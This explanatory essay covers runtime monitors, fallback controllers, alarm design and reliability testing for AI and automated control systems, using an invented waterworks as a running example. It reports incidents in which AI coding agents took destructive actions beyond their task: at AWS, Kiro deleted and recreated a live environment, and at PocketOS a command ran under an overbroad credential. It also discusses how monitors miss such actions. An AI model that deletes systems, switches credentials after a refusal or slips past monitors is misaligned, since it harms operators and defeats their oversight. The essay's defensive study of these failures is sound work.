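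Staff can also count how often an agent is refused permission and investigate any rise, because each refusal shows that the agent attempted something outside its task. They can record which credential each command uses as well. At PocketOS, the system refused no requests, so a count of refusals would not have revealed the problem, but a check that tied each token to one purpose could have stopped the command.

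Fixed rules catch only the dangers engineers thought of. *ProbGuard* (2025) learns from records of past runs how often each situation leads to the next, and estimates the probability that the current run will stay safe. When that probability falls below a threshold, it issues an alert or intervenes. Suppose that after one refused request, the agent tried a different credential in 20% of past runs, and a quarter of those runs went on to break a safety rule. The probability of staying safe after a refusal is then 1 − 0.20 × 0.25, or 95%, and a monitor with a threshold of 97% would step in before the agent tried another credential. The researchers tested the method on autonomous driving and on agents that act physically. A waterworks would struggle to use it at first, because its records would contain no unsafe runs and the estimates would probably be too optimistic.

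### The AWS interruption of December 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption in December 2025 that the Financial Times linked to an AI coding agent. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the newspaper's account, which relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and its solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Financial Times also reported that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them, and that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, as they normally would for such changes.

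Amazon blamed user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It described the event as extremely limited. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer asked about it. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, and that it was a coincidence that AI tools were involved.

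The two accounts differ more over blame than over the mechanism. Amazon concedes that an AI tool was involved, though it calls this a "coincidence", and both accounts describe permissions that were too broad. They also conflict over a second incident, which the Financial Times reported as involving another AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". This may be partly a dispute about definitions, because The Decoder also quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service.

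A permission check would have given the earliest warning. Before Kiro started, it could have compared the engineer's role with what the task needed and flagged that the role could delete a live environment. This holds under either account, since Amazon itself gives the role as the cause. An action check could then have held the deletion command until a second person approved it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. An ordinary availability monitor would have raised an alarm only after the deletion. Repeated runs might have shown that deletion was an unusual choice for Kiro, but neither account includes any.

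None of these checks would have helped much in a case from March 2026. Fortune (2026) relays a Financial Times report that an internal Amazon document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of retail-site incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI, and that in that case an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The engineer presumably had the authority to act, so a permission check would have found nothing wrong. Repeated runs would probably have agreed because each would have used the same outdated page. The age of the documents behind a recommendation is a better signal for such errors.

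### Raising an alarm during a run

Some errors break no explicit rule and appear only in the content of an agent's work. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) treats detecting such errors as a sequential alarm problem. After each step, a separate model scores how likely the output so far is to be safe, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed limit. With a limit of 0.5, scores of 0.95, 0.91 and 0.42 would trigger an alarm at the third step.

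The difficulty is choosing the limit. Schirmer and colleagues take *n* past runs known to be safe and pick the highest limit that satisfies

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R} + \frac{1}{n+1} \leq \varepsilon$$

where *R̂* is the share of those safe runs that the limit would have flagged and *ε* is the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. With 99 safe runs and an *ε* of 5%, the limit may flag four of them (0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05). The engineers therefore note the lowest score in each run and set the limit at the fifth-lowest of these values. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of past runs, and a stricter version holds for nearly all such sets but catches fewer errors.

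The same method can limit missed alarms instead, using runs known to be unsafe. Guaranteeing a missed-alarm rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 such runs, because with fewer the term 1/(*n* + 1) in the formula alone exceeds 5%. A waterworks is unlikely to have 19 recorded failures of its maintenance agent, so it would have to simulate them. The false-alarm guarantee applies to each run, whereas a test martingale's guarantee covers the lifetime of the system. At 50 requests a week, a 5% false-alarm rate would mean up to two or three false alarms a week on average.

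In tests on mathematics problems, this simple monitor flagged wrong solutions about halfway through, on average. More complex monitors based on sequential tests caught more of them, but much later. Part of that difference may be due to how the researchers measured delay. They averaged it only over the errors each monitor caught, and the additional errors may have been harder to spot. An alert halfway through is early enough for a mathematics solution, where nothing happens until the end, but an agent might have closed a valve by then.

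The monitor's performance depended more on the quality of the score than on the statistical method. The monitor caught nearly all of one set of harmful outputs when it used a scoring model trained for the task, but fewer than 80% of people's attempts to provoke harmful answers when it used a general-purpose scoring model. Schirmer and colleagues also tried the score that needs the least computation, the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words. At a false-alarm rate of about 30%, this score caught around half of the wrong mathematics solutions, compared with over 90% for the separate scoring model. A separate model can still make the same errors as the model it reviews, and none of these tests involved operational work.

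### Monitoring a newly connected agent

When an operator first connects an agent to its other systems, the failures may lie in the connections. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, argue that such faults can hide errors in individual tasks. They measure three dimensions of an agent's work:

- **Quality** is whether the result is correct.
- **Suitability** is whether the agent followed its instructions and the required steps.
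- **Efficiency** is the cost in time, computing and human review.

Their monitors also have three scopes. Within-run monitors compare the documents the agent processed in one run. Cross-run monitors compare each run with the others. Structural monitors check whether each part of the system passes on everything it should.

Most of the comparisons count standard deviations from the average and flag anything beyond 2. For cross-run comparisons, Boston and colleagues leave the run under test out of the average. Suppose an agent extracts 95%, 96%, 94%, 95% and 70% of the required fields in five runs. If all five are included, the last run is only 1.8 standard deviations below the average, because it lowers the average and widens the spread. Compared with the other four, it is about 31 standard deviations below. Within-run comparisons keep the document under test in the average. With ten documents,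 none can then be more than about 2.8 standard deviations from the average, so a limit of 3 could never trigger. The trial used about ten documents per run, and the one within-run monitor that relied only on a limit of 3 produced no findings.

The trial tested an auditing agent on 120 invented sets of company documents, with 220 runs in total. For 100 of the companies, the researchers compared a clean set with one that contained a deliberate error. The agent had two known faults. It treated every document as an invoice, and the component meant to compare documents received none to compare. The researchers rated each finding's severity on a four-level scale adapted from a US military safety standard, and only critical findings went to a person. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the number of findings per run, divided by the average.

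| Scope | Findings | Critical findings | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within-run | 10,136 | 0 | 0.02 (main monitor) |
| Cross-run | 97 | 23 | 1.25 |
| Structural | 220 | 220 | 0 |

Contrary to what Boston and colleagues had expected, variation did not distinguish the runs with deliberate errors from the clean ones, because the agent misread nearly every document whether or not it contained an error. Variation did help to separate kinds of fault. The main within-run monitor produced about 46 findings in every run, which pointed to a fixed defect in the software, while the cross-run findings appeared intermittently.

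The paper reports that triage cut the findings for human review from 10,453 to 243, but only 23 of those concerned the agent. The other 220 were the structural findings, all of which came from hidden files that the test software had counted as documents. The researchers had also assigned a severity to each monitor in advance, so the triage mostly sorted findings by which monitor had produced them, and the 23 may not have been the most serious failures. The trial does support checking the connections first. At the waterworks, staff could start by using counts to check whether every maintenance request that enters the agent results in a work order, a refusal or a question.

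### After a supplier updates the model

Operators who use a supplier's language model may receive a new version with little notice. Published guidance on what to check is sparse. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues mapped, only 14 mainly concern whether an agent's behaviour remains valid over time, compared with 105 on behaviour in general.

An operator can keep a set of past requests and run each one several times on both the old and new versions. Suppose the maintenance agent chose pump 2 four times and pump 3 once in five runs on the old version, then pump 2 once and pump 3 four times on the new version. Within each version, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs differ, so a monitor that tracked only this disagreement rate would show 0.4 both times and detect no change. But if staff compare every old run with every new one, 17 of the 25 pairs differ, a rate of 0.68. If the update had changed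 nothing, this rate would also average about 0.4.

Five runs of one request are too few to rely on, so the operator should average over many requests. Running each request only once would be worse, because ordinary variation could look like an effect of the update or hide a real one. Mehta found that single-run evaluations ranked models in the wrong order 29% of the time.

The replay should use the documents and stored memory from the original runs, so that any difference comes from the model. But an agent's behaviour can also drift because its memory or the plant's documents have changed, even if the supplier updates nothing. The waterworks would therefore need to repeat the replay with current documents, both on a schedule and after updates.

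## What happens after an alarm

An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. Suppose the monitor at the invented waterworks catches 90% of bad doses, but the response succeeds only half the time because the valve sticks or the supervisor is elsewhere. The plant prevents harm in 45% of cases. Improving the monitor to catch 99% of bad doses would raise that figure only to 49.5%, while improving the response to work 90% of the time would raise it to 81%.

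Stopping a machine after an alarm can itself be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that is balancing or carrying a load. At the waterworks, stopping the chlorine pump would cause the hazard the monitor is there to prevent. Engineers therefore have to design the response as carefully as the monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. It pairs an advanced controller, which performs well but nobody can fully verify, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe under stated conditions. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) gives an example of the same idea in the Boeing 777, whose main flight-control software was new and whose secondary controller used the Boeing 747's older control laws.

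Decision logic chooses between the two controllers. If the waterworks used Simplex, each 5-minute cycle would run as follows:

1. The model proposes a dose.
2. The decision logic works out which states the plant could reach before the next check if the pump delivered that dose.
3. If the simple controller could still recover from all of those states, the pump delivers the dose.
4. Otherwise the simple controller takes over and sets the dose itself.

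The simple controller might just add a fixed amount of chlorine per cubic metre of water. It would waste chlorine on clear days, but Zheng and colleagues stress that it doesn't have to match the advanced controller's performance. In other systems, the simple controller might brake, hover or limit speed. Engineers have to verify only the simple controller and the decision logic, and they can replace the model without verifying them again.

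### The recoverable set

The decision logic has to switch before the plant becomes unsafe. A car travelling at 100 km/h towards a wall 10 metres away hasn't hit anything yet, but no brake can save it. The recoverable set, *R*, contains only the states from which the fallback can still keep the plant safe:

$$R = \{x : \text{if the fallback takes over at } x, \text{ then } x(t) \in S \text{ for all } t \geq 0\}$$

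Here *x* is the state of the plant when the fallback takes over, *x*(*t*) is its state *t* minutes later, and *S* is the set of safe states.

At the waterworks, let *x* be the chlorine reading at the tank outlet, in warm water. The safe range is 0.8 to 3.0 mg/l. Suppose a limiter on the pump lets the model change the dose every 5 minutes, lowering it by at most 0.05 mg/l or raising it by at most 0.10 mg/l. If the water doesn't change, the outlet reading can fall by at most 0.01 mg/l a minute and rise by at most 0.02 mg/l a minute.

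The fallback sets its first dose within 5 minutes of the switch, and the water it doses takes another 30 minutes to reach the outlet. The outlet reading therefore depends on doses the model set for up to 35 minutes after the switch.

| | Low side (mg/l) | High side (mg/l) |
|---|---|---|
| Safe limit | 0.80 | 3.00 |
| Largest change in 35 minutes | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Edge of the recoverable set | 1.15 | 2.30 |
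| Largest change before the next check | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Point at which to switch | 1.20 | 2.20 |

The plant's normal level of 1.0 mg/l is outside the recoverable set. If the model began to lower the dose steadily, restoring the correct dose once the reading started to fall would be too late to keep the outlet above 0.8 mg/l, so the plant also needs the shut-off valve. It could instead run at 1.5 mg/l, which would use more chlorine but leave room to recover by dosing alone.

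The result is worse in water at 5 °C, where the lower limit is 2.0 mg/l. The low edge of the recoverable set moves up to 2.35, above the high edge of 2.30, so the set is empty. If engineers halved the fastest permitted rise in the dose, the high edge would move to 2.65 and the set would no longer be empty. Limiting how fast the model can act therefore widens the range from which the fallback can recover, but it also slows the response to a flood.

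Most plants have more than one variable, so engineers need a more general method. Sha used Lyapunov functions, which behave like the height of a marble in a bowl. If the whole bowl up to some height lies within the safe limits, and the simple controller always makes the marble roll downwards, every state below that height is recoverable. Engineers can also calculate all the states the plant could reach over the next few minutes. Zheng and colleagues note that software can now do this while the plant runs, within a fixed limit on computing.

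Both methods rely on a model of the plant. If a factory discharged ammonia upstream, the water would use up more chlorine than the model assumes, and the reading could fall faster than 0.01 mg/l a minute. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the real plant could be outside its recoverable set. Engineers can add a margin for this, but a larger margin means switching earlier and more often.

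### Correcting a command

Switching discards everything the model does well because of one bad command. A control barrier function offers a gentler response. It measures how far the plant is from the edge of safety, and a filter adjusts any command that would use up that margin too quickly. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2017) set out the modern form in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*. For a controller that acts in steps, a common version of the condition is:

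$$h(x_{\text{next}}) \geq (1-\gamma)\,h(x_{\text{now}})$$

The function *h* is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge, and *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the largest share of the remaining margin that one step may use. The filter picks the permitted command closest to the model's proposed command, so it leaves a permitted command unchanged.

Suppose engineers at the waterworks predict the outlet chlorine that each dose will produce 30 minutes later, and define the margin *h* as that prediction minus 0.8 mg/l. The last dose should give 1.40 mg/l, so the margin is 0.60. With a *γ* of 0.25, the next dose must leave a margin of at least 0.45, or 1.25 mg/l at the outlet. If the model proposes a dose that would give only 0.50 mg/l, the filter raises it to give 1.25. If the model keeps proposing the same low dose, the filter allows 1.14, then 1.05, then 0.99 mg/l. The predicted level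 approaches 0.8 mg/l but never reaches it.

The filter acts before the pump does, but *h* is based on a prediction that would be too high if the water contained ammonia. The filter also needs to find a permitted command, and there may be none if the pump is already at full power.

A filter can also hide a failing model. In the example, the chlorine level would remain acceptable even if every proposal from the model were dangerous. The plant should therefore record each correction and hand control to the fallback if corrections become frequent. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar system that restricts individual actions for local violations and switches controllers for more serious failures.

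### The aviation standard and the return of control

ASTM F3269 is an aviation standard for this kind of design. ASTM International published it for drones in 2017 and extended it to aircraft systems more generally in 2021. The standard uses the term "complex function" for software that engineers can't assure by the usual methods. A safety monitor watches the aircraft, and a switch passes control from the complex function to a recovery function when the monitor detects that a limit is at risk. An aircraft can have more than one recovery function, such as one that climbs away from terrain and another that lands. As in Simplex, engineers mainly have to assure the monitor, the switch and the recovery functions.

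Engineers must also decide when to return control to the complex function. When a crash is imminent, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system rolls the wings level and pulls up, then returns control to the pilot within seconds, once the aircraft is clear of the ground. This makes sense because the usual causes, such as distraction or a brief loss of consciousness, often pass quickly. But a model that has misread the river is probably no more reliable after another controller has repaired the damage.

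Returning control to the model as soon as the reading recovers can also cause a cycle. Suppose the waterworks runs at 1.5 mg/l and switches to the fallback at 1.20. The fallback restores the level, the model takes over again with the same fault, and the level drops back to 1.20. Requiring a higher level before the return, such as 1.40 mg/l for two hours, would slow the cycle but not end it.

Classic Simplex designs often avoided the problem by never switching back to the advanced controller. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2020) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that relatively little work had been done on returning control, and propose retraining the advanced controller while the simple one runs the plant. Retraining may suit a robot, but the waterworks would need new approval for the retrained model.

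A more cautious method is to let the model propose doses without sending them to the pump. It would make 288 proposals in a day, which staff could compare with what the water needed. The plant would return control to the model only after staff had found the cause of the alarm and the proposals had been acceptable in conditions like those that set it off, such as muddy water after a flood.

### Google's data-centre cooling

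Google applied several of these ideas in its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that controlled cooling equipment directly. An earlier version only made recommendations, but operators found that carrying them out took too much effort and supervision.

Every five minutes, the system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. The system estimated its confidence in each action, discarded the low-confidence ones, and checked the chosen actions against safety limits set by the operators. It then sent the instructions from the cloud to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits. If the AI system violated its constraints or an operator ended AI control, the cooling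 returned to its conventional rules.

The local check is probably the most valuable of these safeguards because it didn't depend on the cloud software that produced the instructions. The fallback was also familiar, since such plants already ran on conventional rules. Google restricted the AI system to a narrower operating range than it could have used, accepting smaller energy savings. Average savings still rose from about 12% to around 30% over roughly nine months.

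These figures are the company's own, and they measure energy use. The announcement did not report how often control returned to the conventional rules or whether any return went badly, so it is good evidence that the design was workable but weaker evidence that its fallback was reliable. The description dates from 2018, and Google may have changed the system since. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues tested a related method at two commercial facilities and reported energy savings of about 9% and 13%.

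### The San Francisco power cut

Google's fallback software could take over without waiting for a person, whereas Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, relied partly on people. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a car may also request confirmation from a remote worker before crossing. The company introduced these checks early in its deployment, out of caution, and they had worked in smaller outages.

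Waymo (2026) described what happened in a January filing to the California Public Utilities Commission. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds a timeline based on the mayor's text messages to Waymo's chief executive.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First signals go dark; cars cross without notable problems | Waymo |
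| About 3:00 pm | Some cars start returning to the depot because Waymo's own facilities have lost power | Waymo |
| 4:00 pm | Waymo tells the *San Francisco Chronicle* that it is still serving the city | Mass Transit |
| About 5:00 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above the usual volume, and replies slow down | Waymo |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor reports a car blocking a fire truck on its way to a fire | Mass Transit |
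| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all the reported locations are clear | Mass Transit |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage. The car later drove on by itself in more than 96% of these cases, and staff or others had to retrieve it in the rest. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the dark signals.

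The city's account is less favourable. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Mary Ellen Carroll, the director of emergency management, told a hearing in March 2026 that problems with the cars began "almost immediately". Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. She said city crews had to move many of the stalled cars, but Waymo mentioned only two in its filing that first responders had moved. Waymo may not have known about the others, because the city was having trouble reaching it.

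In both accounts, remote assistance became overloaded. About 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any one time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Those figures are from early 2026, but they give an idea of the scale, about 43 cars for each assistant. That many assistants can be plenty when cars run into difficulty independently.

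Suppose that 800 cars each need help 1% of the time and that each request occupies one assistant. On average, eight cars need help at any moment. If their difficulties are independent, the chance that more than 20 need help at once is below 1 in 1,000, so a team of 20 seems large enough. If a blackout raises the figure to 10% for every car, 80 cars need help at once, and the team can serve only a quarter of them. These numbers are invented, but the calculation applies to any fallback that many systems share. Its size depends on the assumption that the systems will need help independently, which is false when one event affects them all.

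Delays in remote assistance then add to the demand for it, because a car waiting for an answer can block others. Stanford CIS noted that some robotaxis were blocking each other. Clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. Waiting was reasonable for one uncertain car, but hundreds of cars waiting at junctions obstructed the city's emergency services.

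Waymo detected the first dark traffic signals about five hours before its cars' requests for help surged, and suspended service almost an hour after the surge began. A monitor on each car would have missed the main problem, because each car was working as designed. The useful measure was the number of requests across the fleet. Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dead traffic signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for help less often.

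Those changes address the cause of the December failure, but other shared causes of failure remain. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reports that several cars caused traffic jams in November 2026 when they couldn't get through flooded streets. An alert that counts requests about traffic signals might not respond to a flood, but one that counts every kind of request probably would. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues for backup remote operations that can handle a catastrophic failure, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026).

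Water companies could also make the mistake of planning only for single alarms. Suppose one company runs 12 waterworks with the same dosing model and has one supervisor on duty, who needs 20 minutes to check an alarm. The supervisor can manage one alarm, but if a regional flood sets off all 12, the last check won't start for 3 hours and 40 minutes. The valves would close automatically long before then, which would keep unsafe water from customers, but 12 towns could lose their supply at the same time. The company has to plan its staff and stored water for that event, even if a single alarm is far more common.

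### Alarm load

Even without a shared failure, a control room can receive more alarms than its staff can handle. Two guidance documents for the process industries, EEMUA's Publication 191 and the International Society of Automation's ISA-18.2 standard, treat an average of about one alarm every 10 minutes per operator (around 150 a day) as likely to be acceptable, and twice that as roughly the most an operator can manage. ISA-18.2 defines a flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes, a rate at which an operator is likely to miss some.

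These limits concern workload and don't require any particular share of the alarms to be genuine. For an AI monitor, a low share of genuine alarms can be the bigger problem. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the dosing model's decisions is bad, and the monitor catches 90% of the bad decisions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the good ones. That would be a respectable result in most published tests.

| Decisions in a year | Number | Alarm | No alarm |
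|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | About 11 | About 9 | About 1 |
| Good | About 105,109 | About 1,051 | About 104,058 |

The supervisor therefore gets about 1,060 alarms a year, of which nine are genuine. Bayes' theorem gives the same result as a probability:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.0001}{0.9 \times 0.0001 + 0.01 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.009$$

Fewer than 1% of alarms are genuine, because good decisions outnumber bad ones by almost 10,000 to one. Yet the plant gets about three alarms a day, far below the limits in the guidance. An operator could therefore meet both documents' targets for alarm rates with a monitor that staff have good reason to ignore.

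Catching every bad decision would barely help, because it would add only one genuine alarm a year. To make half the alarms genuine, the plant would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

A second check can achieve much of that reduction. Suppose another monitor with the same error rates has to confirm each alarm, and its errors are independent of the first's. False alarms fall to about 11 a year and genuine ones to between eight and nine, so nearly half the alarms are genuine, but the plant misses about two bad decisions a year instead of one. These figures don't hold if both monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so a hand sample of the water is a better second check than another model trained on the same data.

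False alarms are also costly when the response is automatic. If each of the three daily alarms hands control to the fallback for four hours, the model will be out of use for about half the day. The operator would still be paying for it, and would be under pressure to loosen the monitor's limits.

### People as the fallback

Many systems ultimately rely on a person to take over. Gaube, Langer and colleagues write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that this person must understand the situation to take over safely, and must have enough control to change the outcome. Giving staff responsibility without that control creates only an illusion of human oversight. The waterworks' supervisor would be in this position if the specification named them as the person in charge but only the supplier could disable the model.

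The best measurements of how long people need to take over from automation come from driving. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. A designer who planned for the average driver would therefore give the slowest drivers too little time.

Operators also need time to regain steady control after they take over. *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after an automated system handed over. That figure doesn't apply to a waterworks, where the supervisor may first have to walk to the plant and test the water, but a supervisor who has acknowledged an alarm may likewise still be far from controlling the dose. A takeover test should therefore run until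 the plant is back within its limits.

Operators who have lost their skills find it harder to take over after an alarm. Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* that automation removes the routine work that keeps operators skilled, then leaves them with the cases it can't handle. Later evidence suggests that some skills last better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they had practised little. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising instrument failures.

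If the same pattern holds at a waterworks, staff will remember how to turn the dosing valve but may struggle to decide how much chlorine the water needs. Nine genuine alarms a year among five shift teams is fewer than two per team, which isn't enough practice. The plant could have each team set doses by hand for one shift a month, with the model's proposals hidden and the hard limits still active. CISA also recommends training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

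Human help can be wrong as well as slow. Seven companies that operate driverless vehicles told a US senator that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote workers. The Office of Senator Markey reports that a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo vehicle casts doubt on this claim. The pump's hard limits at the waterworks should therefore apply both to doses the model proposes and to doses a tired supervisor enters at 3 am.

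## How much testing a monitor needs

The earlier calculations assumed that the waterworks' monitor catches 90% of bad doses. An operator who wants to rely on that figure has to demonstrate it. The time this takes depends on the claimed detection rate and on how often the dosing model fails.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose the monitor misses each demand with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that it catches *n* demands in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were 10%, the chance of catching 29 in a row would be 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. A monitor that bad would rarely produce such a run, so after 29 catches and no misses, engineers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of demands. The general rule is:

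$$(1-p)^n \leq 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is very close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small.

At the earlier rate of one bad decision in 10,000, the waterworks has about 10.5 demands a year.

| Detection rate to show | Demands needed, no misses | Years at the waterworks | Demands needed, one miss allowed |
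|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 2.8 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 5.6 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 28 | 473 |

Operating experience alone therefore can't validate a good monitor of a rare failure soon enough to be useful. Improving the dosing model makes its monitor harder to test, because rarer failures take longer to observe.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat every bad decision as a separate demand. If a flood causes six bad doses in half an hour, the monitor will probably catch all six or none. If bad decisions always came in groups of six, the plant would have fewer than two independent demands a year, and it would take about 17 years to collect 29.

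The test also fails many good monitors. A monitor that catches 95% of demands has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row, so it would usually fail to demonstrate even a 90% catch rate. Allowing one miss in 46 demands raises its chance of passing to 32%. The operator has to choose the rule before starting, because extending a failed test until it passes would let poor monitors through.

A company with 12 identical waterworks could pool their results and collect 299 demands in under two and a half years. But Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that the same software can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Test results from eleven sites on clear lakes, for example, would provide little evidence about a twelfth on a muddy river.

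### The limits set out in 1993

Aviation engineers face a harder version of this problem because they need far lower failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. It would run for about 10 billion hours on average before failing, so testers with one copy would wait more than a million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

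Finding and fixing faults doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used records of a program that failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, and on 0.08% after six. By extending this trend, they estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, which allows about 2.8 failures in 10¹⁵ inputs at ten inputs a second. Finding the last bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

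Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer with no prior opinion should believe after a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They derived this chance of surviving another *t* hours:

$$P(\text{no failure for another } t \text{ hours}) = \frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 without failure is one half. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more failure-free hours must first see a billion hours without failure. An observer with stronger prior beliefs needs less testing, but most of the confidence then comes from those beliefs. A supplier's good record adds little confidence. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, Littlewood and Strigini put its chance of succeeding again at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 92% after ten successes.

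Littlewood and Strigini preferred to design plants that don't need such reliable software. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time assumed that safety-critical software would fail at least once in 10,000 demands, and relied on separate safety mechanisms for the rest of the protection. Demonstrating even that level takes 30,000 demands. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they denied having set any universal limit, because what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available. They also noted that requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed one failure in a billion demands, a hundredth of the rate allowed for Sizewell B 20 years earlier.

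The waterworks can accept a failure rate higher than one in a billion. If one decision in 10,000 is bad and the monitor misses 1% of those, one decision in a million is both bad and missed, or about one every ten years. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 3 million decisions, or 28 years, which is also how long it would take for 299 bad decisions to occur in normal operation. Assessing the model and the monitor separately saves time only because engineers can produce bad decisions on purpose and test the monitor on those.

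### A certificate for one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a statistical certificate for AI systems, modelled on aviation. A public authority first sets the acceptable failure probability and the range of disturbances the model must withstand, such as glare or noise on a camera. The developer then tests the model with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the model passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is within the limit. Levy and Perl say developers can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance the sample size needed for a limit of one in a billion at 99% confidence, but they don't give the result.

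Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of *n* independent measurements, each between 0 and 1, is likely to be from the true average. *ProTIP* (2024) gives the usual form, which covers errors in both directions. A certificate only has to rule out a failure rate that is too high, which takes slightly fewer tests:

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2m^2}$$

Here *α* is the accepted chance of being wrong and *m* is the margin. Even if no test fails, the upper bound is *m*, so *m* can't exceed one in a billion. With an *α* of 1%, the sample size is 4.6 / (2 × 10⁻¹⁸), or 2.3 × 10¹⁸. The zero-failure rule at the same confidence requires 4.6/*p*, or 4.6 × 10⁹ tests.

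| Method | Tests needed | Time at 1,000 tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding's inequality | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 73 million years |
| Zero-failure rule | 4.6 × 10⁹ | 53 days |

The difference is so large because Hoeffding's inequality also has to cover failure rates near 50%, where results vary most from sample to sample, while the zero-failure rule uses the fact that nothing failed. Levy and Perl call Hoeffding's bounds "notoriously conservative", and a developer would do better with the zero-failure rule. The waterworks would take about 44,000 years to make 4.6 billion real decisions. Testing that many simulated inputs over 53 days is feasible, but a single failure would invalidate the claim, and someone would need a reliable way to judge all the answers.

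Published tests of the tools have been far less precise. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested an image classifier on 100 images per category with a margin of 5 percentage points, which is 50 million times as wide as one in a billion. For 100 measurements that can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees only that the chance of an error that large in a given direction is at most 61%. They reported a chance below 0.16% for every category because they assumed the measurements lay in a much narrower range, within five standard deviations of the average.

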